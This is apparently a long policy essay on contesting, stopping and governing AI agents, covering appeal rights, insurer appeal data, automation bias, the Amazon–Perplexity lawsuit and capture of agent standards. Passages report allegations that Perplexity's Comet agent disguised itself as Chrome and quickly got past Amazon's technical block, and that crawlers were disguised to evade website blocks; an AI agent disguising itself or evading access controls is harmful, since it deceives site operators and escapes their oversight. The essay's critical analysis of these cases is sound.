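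The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to providing the whole sequence, though only for decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post, a shop's listing or an account. The platform must give reasons. The user can then complain to the platform free of charge, and Article 20(6) prohibits the platform from deciding complaints solely by automated means. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

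| Right | Reasons | Human reviewer | Deadline | Can the reviewer bind the institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, on request | Yes, inside the organisation | Usually one month | Yes, but the organisation chooses the reviewer |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes, on request | No | None stated | No reviewer |
| US credit notices | Yes | No | 30 days for the notice | No reviewer |
| DSA internal complaint | Yes | Yes, inside the platform | "Timely" | Yes, but the platform chooses the reviewer |
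| DSA dispute body | Yes | Yes, outside the platform | Usually 90 days | No |

None of these rights provides an outside reviewer whose decision is binding, although people can still go to court. They also don't require institutions to reopen similar cases.

### Rules, standards and substance

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that most American proposals would regulate AI systems in advance or as a whole. They want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well, modelled on due process. To compare existing rights of this kind, they classify them by two features. The first is whether the right sets out a precise procedure (a rule) or a general aim that institutions must work out how to meet (a standard). The second is whether it guarantees only a process or also gives the person a substantive entitlement that decides who should win.

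| | Process only | Process and a substantive entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | American copyright takedown notices | American credit-card billing disputes |
| Standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

The billing dispute is the most useful model for everyday purchases. A cardholder knows how long she has to complain, when the bank must answer, and what counts as an error. Under Article 22, by contrast, a company must let her contest the decision but can largely choose how. It might assign the complaint to an experienced manager or to a temporary worker following a script. Article 22 also provides no test for whether the company should reverse its decision, so she must find one in another law or in her contract.

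Precise rules seem better for refunds, bookings and small claims, where the same facts come up thousands of times. But rules can be too rigid, and they can invite abuse, as takedown rules do by letting anyone with a plausible form start the process. Decisions about benefits and medical care need more room for judgement, so a standard makes sense there if an outsider enforces it.

### What happens when people appeal

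The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's insurance for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment, known as prior authorization. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The data do not separate decisions by software from decisions by people, so they do not measure how often AI is wrong.

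In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This reversal rate is lower than in earlier figures, but the decline may not be real, because the new figures cover fewer insurers and leave out urgent appeals. They also omit the number of appeals, so 2024 is the latest year for which anyone can calculate how many refusals were corrected.

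Even when most appeals succeed, the process reverses few refusals if few people appeal. If people appeal 12% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals, the process reverses 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6% of all refusals. Out of 1,000 refusals, people appeal 120 and win 96. Nobody reviews the other 880, so any figure for the number of mistakes among them is an assumption. In the table, every reversal counts as correcting a mistake, and the 24 refusals that reviewers upheld count as correct.

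| Share of the 880 that were wrong | Wrong refusals left standing | Share of all wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the same as among appeals | 704 | 12% |
| 40% | 352 | 21% |
| 20% | 176 | 35% |
| 10% | 88 | 52% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some refusals are also reversed because a doctor sends a missing document, and those refusals may have been reasonable when they were made. But even if only one in ten of the unexamined refusals was wrong, appeals would correct barely half of the mistakes.

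KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that government inspectors found Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests for stays in skilled nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18% of those refusals and won 95% of the appeals, compared with 43% of appeals for inpatient rehabilitation. KFF suggests that insurers may be routinely refusing nursing care that they should approve. Alternatively, insurers may concede appeals to avoid an independent review, where a loss would hurt their public quality ratings. Either way, a company that expects few appeals can save money by refusing requests and approving them only when patients appeal.

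### The record of Europe's dispute bodies

Platforms' own complaint systems handle far more cases than independent dispute bodies do. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body based in Dublin, received just over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

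Appeals Centre Europe made roughly 10,300 decisions that year, and users won 88% of them. That figure is almost useless as a measure of how often platforms were wrong, because in 72% of the decisions the platform never sent the disputed material and the Centre ruled for the user by default. When the Centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The lack of material was worst for account suspensions. More than 5,000 eligible users challenged one, but the Centre received enough material to review fewer than 150. A missing log would likewise prevent a reviewer from examining an AI agent's decision.

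Winning does not guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions are not binding and platforms need only engage "in good faith". The Centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports better data from User Rights, a body in Berlin. In 2025 TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that the system matters, but the 13% figure does little to support that case.

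The gap between two companies under the same law suggests that cooperation depends heavily on the company. Regulators have started to put pressure on companies. In November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta must now give users a text box to explain an appeal and let them attach up to three files. The Commission had provisionally found that users could do neither. In the same month it published an outside study of the dispute system. According to the Commission's summary, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, the study concluded that the system works but needs clearer law, better exchange of information and more good faith. A wider evaluation of the Act opened on 4 December.

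This model should be changed in two ways for agents that refuse refunds or claims. A default decision should bind the institution, so that it loses the case if it withholds the record. Decisions on small sums should also bind it, with a right to go to court afterwards. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that the DSA's drafters avoided binding decisions because they feared handing courts' work to private bodies. That concern is serious in disputes about political speech, but much weaker in a dispute about $580.

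### Do human reviewers just agree with the machine?

A right to human review does little if the human approves whatever the software decided, and several experiments suggest this can happen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

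For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a setting closer to the bank's, in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight such policies require. He warned that requiring oversight can make a bad system look legitimate.

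However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's, so the problem may be that people defer to any confident adviser.

The experiments also differ from an appeal because participants were making a first decision with the machine's advice in front of them, and nobody was arguing the other side. In an appeal, an applicant can say that the agent misread her payslip and attach the payslip. Insurers that reverse 67% of appealed refusals, and platforms that reverse 30%, are not upholding every original decision. The experiments are stronger evidence against a different practice, in which an employee glances at each of an agent's decisions before it goes out and the company calls that human review.

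The design of the review also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions if they had to decide for themselves first or wait before seeing the suggestion. Participants disliked these arrangements, which is a good reason not to make them optional for reviewers. A bank could show its reviewer the application and the complaint, record the reviewer's provisional decision, and only then reveal the agent's. It could also include some refusals it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer catches.

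Outside scrutiny may help too. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed-care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and the individual insurance marketplaces have no such automatic medical review. In 2025, the Medicaid plans reversed only 47% of appealed refusals, and marketplace insurers only 43%. KFF notes that government inspectors have suggested the automatic review makes insurers more careful. The programmes differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

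### When agents file the appeals

People rarely appeal, partly because appealing is tedious. AI agents can remove the tedium, and could soon contest every refusal on their users' behalf at almost no cost. If a review takes half an hour, the 120 appeals in the illustration take 60 hours, but appeals from all 1,000 people would take 500. Reviewers may respond by rushing, which would harm the people with the best cases.

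The extra work would, however, get more people what the institution owed them. If 20% of the unexamined refusals were wrong, the additional appeals would raise the number of corrections from 96 to 272. Some evidence suggests that appeals filed in bulk can still be well founded. Three European organisations sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about harmful posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre sided with them in 68% of those it reviewed, according to its chief executive, Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. The Centre's average for disputes of that type was 63%, though an agent that appeals indiscriminately would succeed less often.

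One response is to charge complainants a fee and refund it if they win. Fiala and Husovec tested this in a laboratory game before the DSA became law. They found that outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate when complainants paid a "not negligible" fee that was refunded if they won. The final law allows only a nominal fee, and no dispute body now charges one. Users can choose their dispute body, so one that charged would lose business to the others. Sullivan and colleagues, drawing on experience with an industry working group of online platforms, argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality.

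A fee would discourage agents from filing weak appeals over small sums, but it would do little to stop weak appeals over large ones. Suppose the fee is €10, refunded if the appeal succeeds, and the appeal has a 10% chance of success. On a €50 claim, the agent can expect to win €5 and lose €9 in fees, so a sensible agent would not file. On a €580 claim, it can expect to win €58, so it would file. A €10 fee may also stop a poor person with a good case. Institutions should waive it for people on low incomes and for anyone who received no reasons for the decision and so could not judge their chances.

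Legislators could instead let institutions reject abusive filings. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the governments' version of the Digital Omnibus would let an organisation refuse data requests as excessive if it could show an abusive intention, such as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A similar rule could reasonably apply to a person who files a thousand appeals. It should not apply when many people's agents each file one, even if the wording is identical, because identical complaints often indicate the same mistake. Reviewers could group those cases, decide a few in full, and apply the result to the rest unless someone shows that their case is different.

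The shortage of appeals and the possible flood of them both arise because correction depends on who complains. The most serious decisions should be reviewed automatically. If an agent proposes to stop someone's benefits or refuse urgent care, an independent person should examine the case before the decision takes effect, whether or not anyone objects. Reviewing every refused refund this way would be far too expensive.

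Random sampling costs less. Suppose a company's agent refuses 100,000 claims a year that nobody appeals. An outside reviewer picks 400 at random and finds that 80 were wrong. That means an estimated 20% of all the refusals were wrong, plus or minus about four percentage points. At half an hour each, the reviews take 200 hours, and the same number of reviews would give about the same precision for a company with a million refusals. A regulator could set a limit, such as 5%, above which the company must re-examine every refusal of the same kind and pay the people it wrongly turned down. The company would then have a reason to fix its agent before the reviewer drew the sample, and the applicant with the misread payslip might get her loan without discovering the mistake herself.

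## Can people and institutions refuse an agent or stop using one?

Someone who has lost money through an agent may want to stop dealing with it rather than ask for a review. The Delta passenger could fly with another airline next time, and the traveller with the $580 ticket could find another shopping agent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which means staying and complaining. Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if its customers have somewhere better to go and can leave without much expense or difficulty.

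Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway performed badly for years even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, left. The railway could rely on public money, so losing them hardly hurt it. Exit also achieves little when competitors share the same fault. If every airline's refund agent is equally bad, each airline loses some angry passengers and gains some from its rivals.

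A person may want to avoid an institution's AI agent, a principal may want to stop or replace their own, and an institution may want to turn away other people's agents.

### Reaching a person

Neither the EU nor the United States gives people a general right to deal with a human instead of an AI agent. Several narrower laws do so for particular services:

- Since 19 June 2026, EU consumers who buy financial services online can ask for a human if the firm uses a tool such as a chatbot to explain the contract. The right applies before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards.
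- The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools.
- Spain's customer service law of December 2025 bans large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as energy and transport, from offering only automated help. They must normally answer calls within three minutes. The law gave them a year to comply.
- An American law of 2024 requires airlines to let customers reach a live employee by phone, chat or text at any hour, free of charge.

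The American law would do little for the Delta passenger, who says she reached Delta's staff but they could not help her. Even when staff can help, a right to reach them needs a time limit like Spain's, because otherwise a company could leave callers on hold until they gave up and went back to the chatbot.

Rights to avoid automation in public services are patchy. Spain's administrative procedure law lets most individuals choose whether to deal with the state electronically. In March 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human, where practicable. Its replacement guidance of April 2025 dropped the opt-out but kept human oversight and appeals for the most serious uses.

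### Cancelling a subscription

People also need to be able to leave a company without first arguing with its agent. In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted its "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. The rule would have barred companies from making customers talk to an employee or a chatbot to cancel unless they had done so to sign up.

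A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The commission had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for any rule with an annual economic effect above $100 million. The commission began a new rulemaking in early 2026.

In the meantime, a 2010 statute protects American subscribers by requiring online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. German law is more specific. Since July 2022 it has required a cancellation button on websites where consumers can take out subscriptions.

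AI agents could make cancelling a subscription harder or easier. A company's agent can keep offering discounts for as long as the customer will listen, but a customer's agent can deal with the offers for her. A company that bans outside agents would therefore also protect its subscription income. Legislators could prevent this by requiring companies to accept a clear cancellation from a customer's agent, even if they accept nothing else from it.

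### Stopping an agent halfway

Suppose the traveller signs an open mandate one morning that lets her agent buy a ticket while she is at work. That afternoon she learns that her trip is cancelled and tells the agent to stop. If the agent has malfunctioned or an attacker has hijacked it, her instruction may have no effect. The mandate is still validly signed, and the airline has no way of knowing that she has changed her mind.

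If a customer wants to stop an agent from buying her a flight, the best place to do it is her digital wallet. Under AP2, the payment protocol that Google started, the wallet must release a payment token for each purchase. If she cancels the mandate (her authorization for the purchase) there, the wallet can refuse to release the token, whatever the agent does. Once the wallet has issued the token, only the airline or its payment processor can prevent the sale. After the airline accepts the order, she has a contract and must rely on whatever right she has to cancel it.

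Someone who stops using an agent also has a legal reason to tell the people it deals with. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, explains that apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends when the other side can no longer reasonably believe the agent has permission. If the traveller told only her agent to stop, the airline could probably still hold her to the purchase.

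European payment law generally prevents a payer from revoking a card payment once she has given the merchant her consent. It is unclear how this rule applies to open mandates. If signing a mandate counts as consent, the payer could never revoke it. It makes more sense to treat her as consenting when the agent presents the mandate, which would let her revoke it until then.

Stopping an agent immediately can also do harm. An agent rearranging a trip may have cancelled the old hotel but not yet booked the new one. A good stop command would therefore block new payments at once and then show the user what the agent has finished, what is still pending and what she can undo.

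### Changing providers

A traveller who has lost confidence in her agent may still hesitate to replace it, because it has learned a lot about her and a new provider would have to start again unless she could transfer that knowledge. She could transfer some of it under EU law.

| What she wants to move | Can she take it with her? |
|---|---|
| Her instructions and stated preferences | Yes |
| Her searches and purchases | Generally yes |
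| What the agent inferred about her | Probably not |
| Her mandates | No, she must sign new ones |
| Passwords and payment tokens | She should replace them |

The first three rows reflect Article 20 of the GDPR, which entitles people to receive the data they provided in a format that software can read, and to have it sent directly to another provider where technically feasible. European regulators interpret "provided" to include activity that a service observed, such as a search history, but not conclusions that the service drew. The traveller can therefore take the preference for aisle seats that she told her agent about, but probably not the agent's inference that she will pay about $40 to avoid a dawn flight, though this may be the most useful information it holds. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the state's privacy law entitles consumers who ask for their data to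 receive such inferences too.

The EU's Data Act may also help, because since September 2025 it has required cloud and online software providers to let customers switch, normally with no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition. A hosted agent could well count as such a service. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The Digital Markets Act goes further and requires continuous, real-time data portability, but only from the services of very large companies that the European Commission has designated. Virtual assistants are among the types of service that the Digital Markets Act can cover.

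An open mandate names the old agent's key, so the new agent cannot use the mandate. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise anyone with a copy of the file could spend her money. For the same reason, her new provider should get fresh credentials, and she should cancel the old ones wherever she used them, since no portability law does this for her.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The longest dispute over whether a business can refuse its customers' agents began in November 2024. Perplexity, an AI company, had launched a feature that bought goods on Amazon through Prime accounts it managed. Amazon objected, and says Perplexity agreed to stop. In July 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which could shop through a customer's own Amazon account.

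PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Comet sent the same identifying text as Google's Chrome browser, so Amazon's engineers had to analyse network traffic to tell its visits from those of ordinary shoppers. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. After more warnings, Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

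Amazon argued that Comet put customers' accounts at risk and might not find them the best price or delivery. It also complained about the cost of filtering agents out of its advertising figures, since advertisers pay for human viewers. Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying and argued that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements. Both companies' arguments had some merit, since security researchers had found serious flaws in Comet, and Amazon's advertising brought in $17.7 billion in one quarter of 2025.

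On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reported. On this view, a customer cannot let an agent into her account unless the shop also agrees. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

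The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
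4. The Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that this person was the customer. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person". The judges were also reluctant to read a criminal statute broadly, because Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for using an agent. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

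The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered the worry about prices and products abstract and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

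The decision concerned a temporary order and covered only access under the two computer statutes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as in tort. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. The judges also left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers.

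Amazon asked a larger group of judges to rehear the appeal, but the court refused on 10 September, and no judge requested a vote. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since cut back the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

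Under the appeals court's test, a provider's liability may depend on whether its agent runs on the customer's computer or on one in a data centre, although this makes little difference to the customer or the shop. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. Meta's agent Muse uses a cloud computer that Meta provides for each user, so a court might treat it differently from Comet.

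### Refusal by contract

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began showing a notice to people who sent Meta's agent Muse to its store. The notice stated that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would visit, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture customers' passwords. Meta had already stated that Muse cannot see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found no published evidence for Amazon's claim and no independent check of Meta's.

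These complaints are about Meta, but the Conditions of Use bind the shopper. The Ninth Circuit's decision also suggests that the shopper may be responsible, because if she is the one who accesses the store, she is also the one who may be breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A shop would gain little from suing its own customers, but it could close their accounts. Losing an account with years of orders and a Prime subscription would be a severe penalty for a choice that the agent's provider encouraged.

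To enforce such terms, a shop must also be able to recognise the agent. Amazon recognised both Comet and Muse, but a small shop has no engineers to study network traffic.

### Shops that never agreed to Buy for Me

Some small shops have received orders from an Amazon agent they had not asked to deal with. Amazon's Buy for Me feature, launched in April 2025, shows products from other companies' websites in Amazon's search results. If a customer wants one, Amazon's agent buys it from the other site. By November 2025 the feature covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000 (GeekWire).

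Angie Chua, who runs a stationery business in California, had chosen not to sell on Amazon. In December 2025 she noticed orders from addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon", many of them for things she no longer sold or had run out of. One of her vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a picture of trousers. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reports similar complaints from four other merchants. Amanda Stewart found all 4,000 products from her children's clothing shop listed. Sammy Gorin, an artist, was able to order an item from the password-protected wholesale section of her own website, where prices are lower and orders are exempt from sales tax.

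Chua's survey drew 145 responses from businesses that believed Amazon had listed their goods without consent. Since the businesses chose to respond, the survey can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Some merchants may welcome the extra sales. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, did not worry about the mysterious orders until customers started complaining.

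Amazon replied that any business can opt out by e-mail and that it removes those businesses promptly. Amazon does part of what it demands of others. Buy for Me identifies itself, and Amazon stops when a shop objects, whereas Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from Muse when Amazon asked. But Amazon also complained that Meta had never told it Muse was coming, and the small shops make the same complaint about Amazon. An opt-out is of little use to merchants who don't know they have been included, and several learned about the listings only from a video that Chua posted.

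The shops had a stronger objection to the listings than to the purchases. An agent that buys one sticker for one customer is much like any other shopper. But Amazon also displayed the shops' goods in its own store, sometimes inaccurately, and left the shops to cancel orders and issue refunds. A company should ask before advertising another shop's products this way. An agent placing a single order on a customer's instructions should only have to identify itself and leave if the shop objects.

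### When the shop and the customer disagree

Even that modest rule creates a conflict, because a customer loses the use of an agent whenever a shop turns it away. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a critique of the March ruling, McCarthy sees no good reason why someone who may log in to Amazon and buy a toaster shouldn't have software do it for her. He accepts that platforms have real interests in security and fraud prevention, and wants courts to distinguish malicious automation from disclosed software that follows a user's instructions. The argument is strongest for a blind customer who cannot use the shop's website without an agent, because a shop that refuses the agent effectively refuses her.

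News publishers make the best case for the other side. Digital Content Next, a trade association whose members include The New York Times and the BBC's commercial arm, supported Amazon in court. It argued that publishers who cannot tell agents from human readers will be unable to measure their audiences accurately and will find it harder to sell advertising (Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*). A shop still makes a sale when an agent buys from it, but an agent that summarises an article may take everything the publisher had to offer and give nothing in return.

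European banking law offers a useful compromise. Banks must let licensed payment and account services access a customer's online account if the customer agrees, even when those services compete with the bank. The services must identify themselves, and the bank can refuse one access only if it has objective evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must report the refusal to its regulator.

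A similar rule could require very large marketplaces to admit any agent that identified itself and acted for a customer with an account, unless they could show a specific security problem or an excessive burden on their systems. They could not refuse agents because of lost advertising, but they could charge all agents the same published fee. Small shops could keep the right to refuse any agent, since their customers can easily buy elsewhere. Some merchants will want the business anyway. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*.

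United refuses bookings from outside agents. A traveller who dislikes this can choose another airline on most routes from a big city, but not from a small airport that only United serves.

### When there is nowhere else to go

People who cannot stop dealing with an agent depend on being able to complain about its decisions or challenge them. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to average welfare recipients' annual income across the year and demand repayment of benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people, who had no other welfare agency to turn to. In 2017 a tribunal member began finding such debts unlawful in individual cases, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. A test case in the federal court and a class action forced it to stop and repay the money.

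Private companies can limit customers' ability to challenge them as well as their ability to leave. Amazon's new conditions of use, announced in August 2026, send most customers' legal claims to binding arbitration and prohibit class actions, according to Law360's *Amazon Revives Arbitration Clause, Bars Class Actions*. Someone who finds Amazon hard to replace may therefore be unable to join other customers in challenging it. Legislators who let a dominant company refuse outside agents should at least preserve customers' right to bring claims against it together.

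A right to avoid a benefits agency's AI agent gives people a real choice only if the alternative is about as good. If the agent decides a claim in two minutes and a caseworker takes six weeks, someone who needs the money for rent will use the agent even if she would rather not. An agency can reduce this pressure by publishing both waiting times, making provisional payments in urgent cases, and backdating successful claims to the day the person applied.

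## Can the companies that control agents take over the rules?

Most of the protections described so far need organisations to write the receipt format, keep the register of agents, store the logs, audit them and hear disputes. The companies that ought to answer for agents currently do much of this work themselves or pay for it.

Capture happens when those a rule is meant to bind gain control of it, or of the records and forums that support it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake will work harder to influence it than a public whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a rule that leaves customers to pay for agents' mistakes costs ten million users $2 a year each and saves providers $20 million. A user would have little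 reason to attend a standards meeting over $2, but a provider could have enough at stake to send a team of engineers.

If the companies that control agents take over the rules, the traveller with the $580 ticket could be worse off than if there were no rules. If her agent's provider helped design the mandate, holds the only log and chose the arbitrator, she could follow every step of the complaints procedure and still lose. The provider could then cite the procedure as proof that it had treated her fairly.

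### Who writes the standards?

Google wrote AP2, and Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google's help. Both companies gave their work to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. Google said the transfer would keep AP2 "platform-agnostic and community-led". PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* said it would also help keep Google deeply embedded in the field. Both can be true, and how much influence Google keeps over the rules depends largely on who votes on them.

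Under the FIDO Alliance's *Membership Agreement* (2015), only the board can approve a specification. Each board member has one vote, and a finished standard needs the support of 66% of the board. The board also appoints the chairs of the working groups, which draft the standards. Government agencies can join these groups but cannot vote in them. The agreement is old, but a newer FIDO Alliance summary of members' rights still reserves board votes and chairs for board members.

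The FIDO Alliance lists 44 board-level members, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Visa, Mastercard and several large banks. The list includes no consumer organisation. When the alliance began its work on agents, members from Mastercard and Visa chaired the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the group on agent authentication, according to the FIDO Alliance (2026).

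Google cannot dictate the result. If the 2015 voting rule still applies, a standard needs 30 of the 44 votes, so any 15 members can block it. The members' interests also conflict, since a bank would rather see an AI company pay for an agent's mistakes than pay for them itself. But the easiest compromise may be to leave the loss with the customer, who has no vote, even if no one intends to harm her.

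Such a choice can look technical, as it does in AP2. The first version let a mandate require a refundable purchase, but v0.2 has no constraint for this. Nothing suggests that anyone dropped it to protect providers or airlines, and engineers often narrow a design to what software can easily check. Still, a consumer representative might have asked what would happen to people who wanted refunds.

The usual remedy for a closed group is an open one such as the IETF, which anyone can join in developing the Web Bot Auth protocol for signed requests. Companies try to influence the IETF too, and EFF (2026), the American digital rights group, complains that some are trying to build their business models into its standards. But objectors there can at least speak, and the public can read what they said. The minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025) record three participants objecting to the Web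 Bot Auth documents and asking the group to define the problem first. Another expected the protocol's overall effect to be negative. The chairs postponed the detailed proposals to discuss the purpose of the work.

### Who runs the register?

Whoever keeps a widely used list of trusted agents has some power over which agents can do business. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing it of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused users' assistants with crawlers and had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic. Cloudflare may well have been right, but it both made the accusation and imposed the penalty. It had also just begun offering websites a way to charge AI companies for crawling, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

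A list can favour established companies even if its keeper is fair. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that agents must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and traffic thresholds, and lose their place if they become inactive. A new agent would struggle to reach the traffic threshold if websites turned it away for not being on the list.

Cloudflare has proposed a simple registry format that anyone can use, which is a partial answer. Each registry lists web addresses where agents publish their keys. A website can import several registries at once, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, so it could accept agents approved by a consumer group as well as those approved by Cloudflare. But many website owners would probably never change the default list, and Cloudflare serves about a fifth of all websites. A company with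 that much reach should have to give reasons for removing an agent and let an outsider hear the appeal.

The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) would let an agent prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, so a shop could not single out a competitor's agent. But someone would still decide who belonged to the group, and a customer with a complaint would find it harder to identify the agent.

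### Who keeps the evidence?

A lawsuit against Tesla shows what can happen when the defendant holds the records. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida. The car sent data about the crash to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla later told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it could not find the most important records. The lawyers hired a specialist, who recovered them from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it had handled the data clumsily, without meaning to hide it, and challenged the verdict.

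The plaintiffs had two advantages that the traveller with the $580 ticket lacks. A copy of the data had survived outside Tesla's control, and their claim was large enough to justify paying a specialist to find it.

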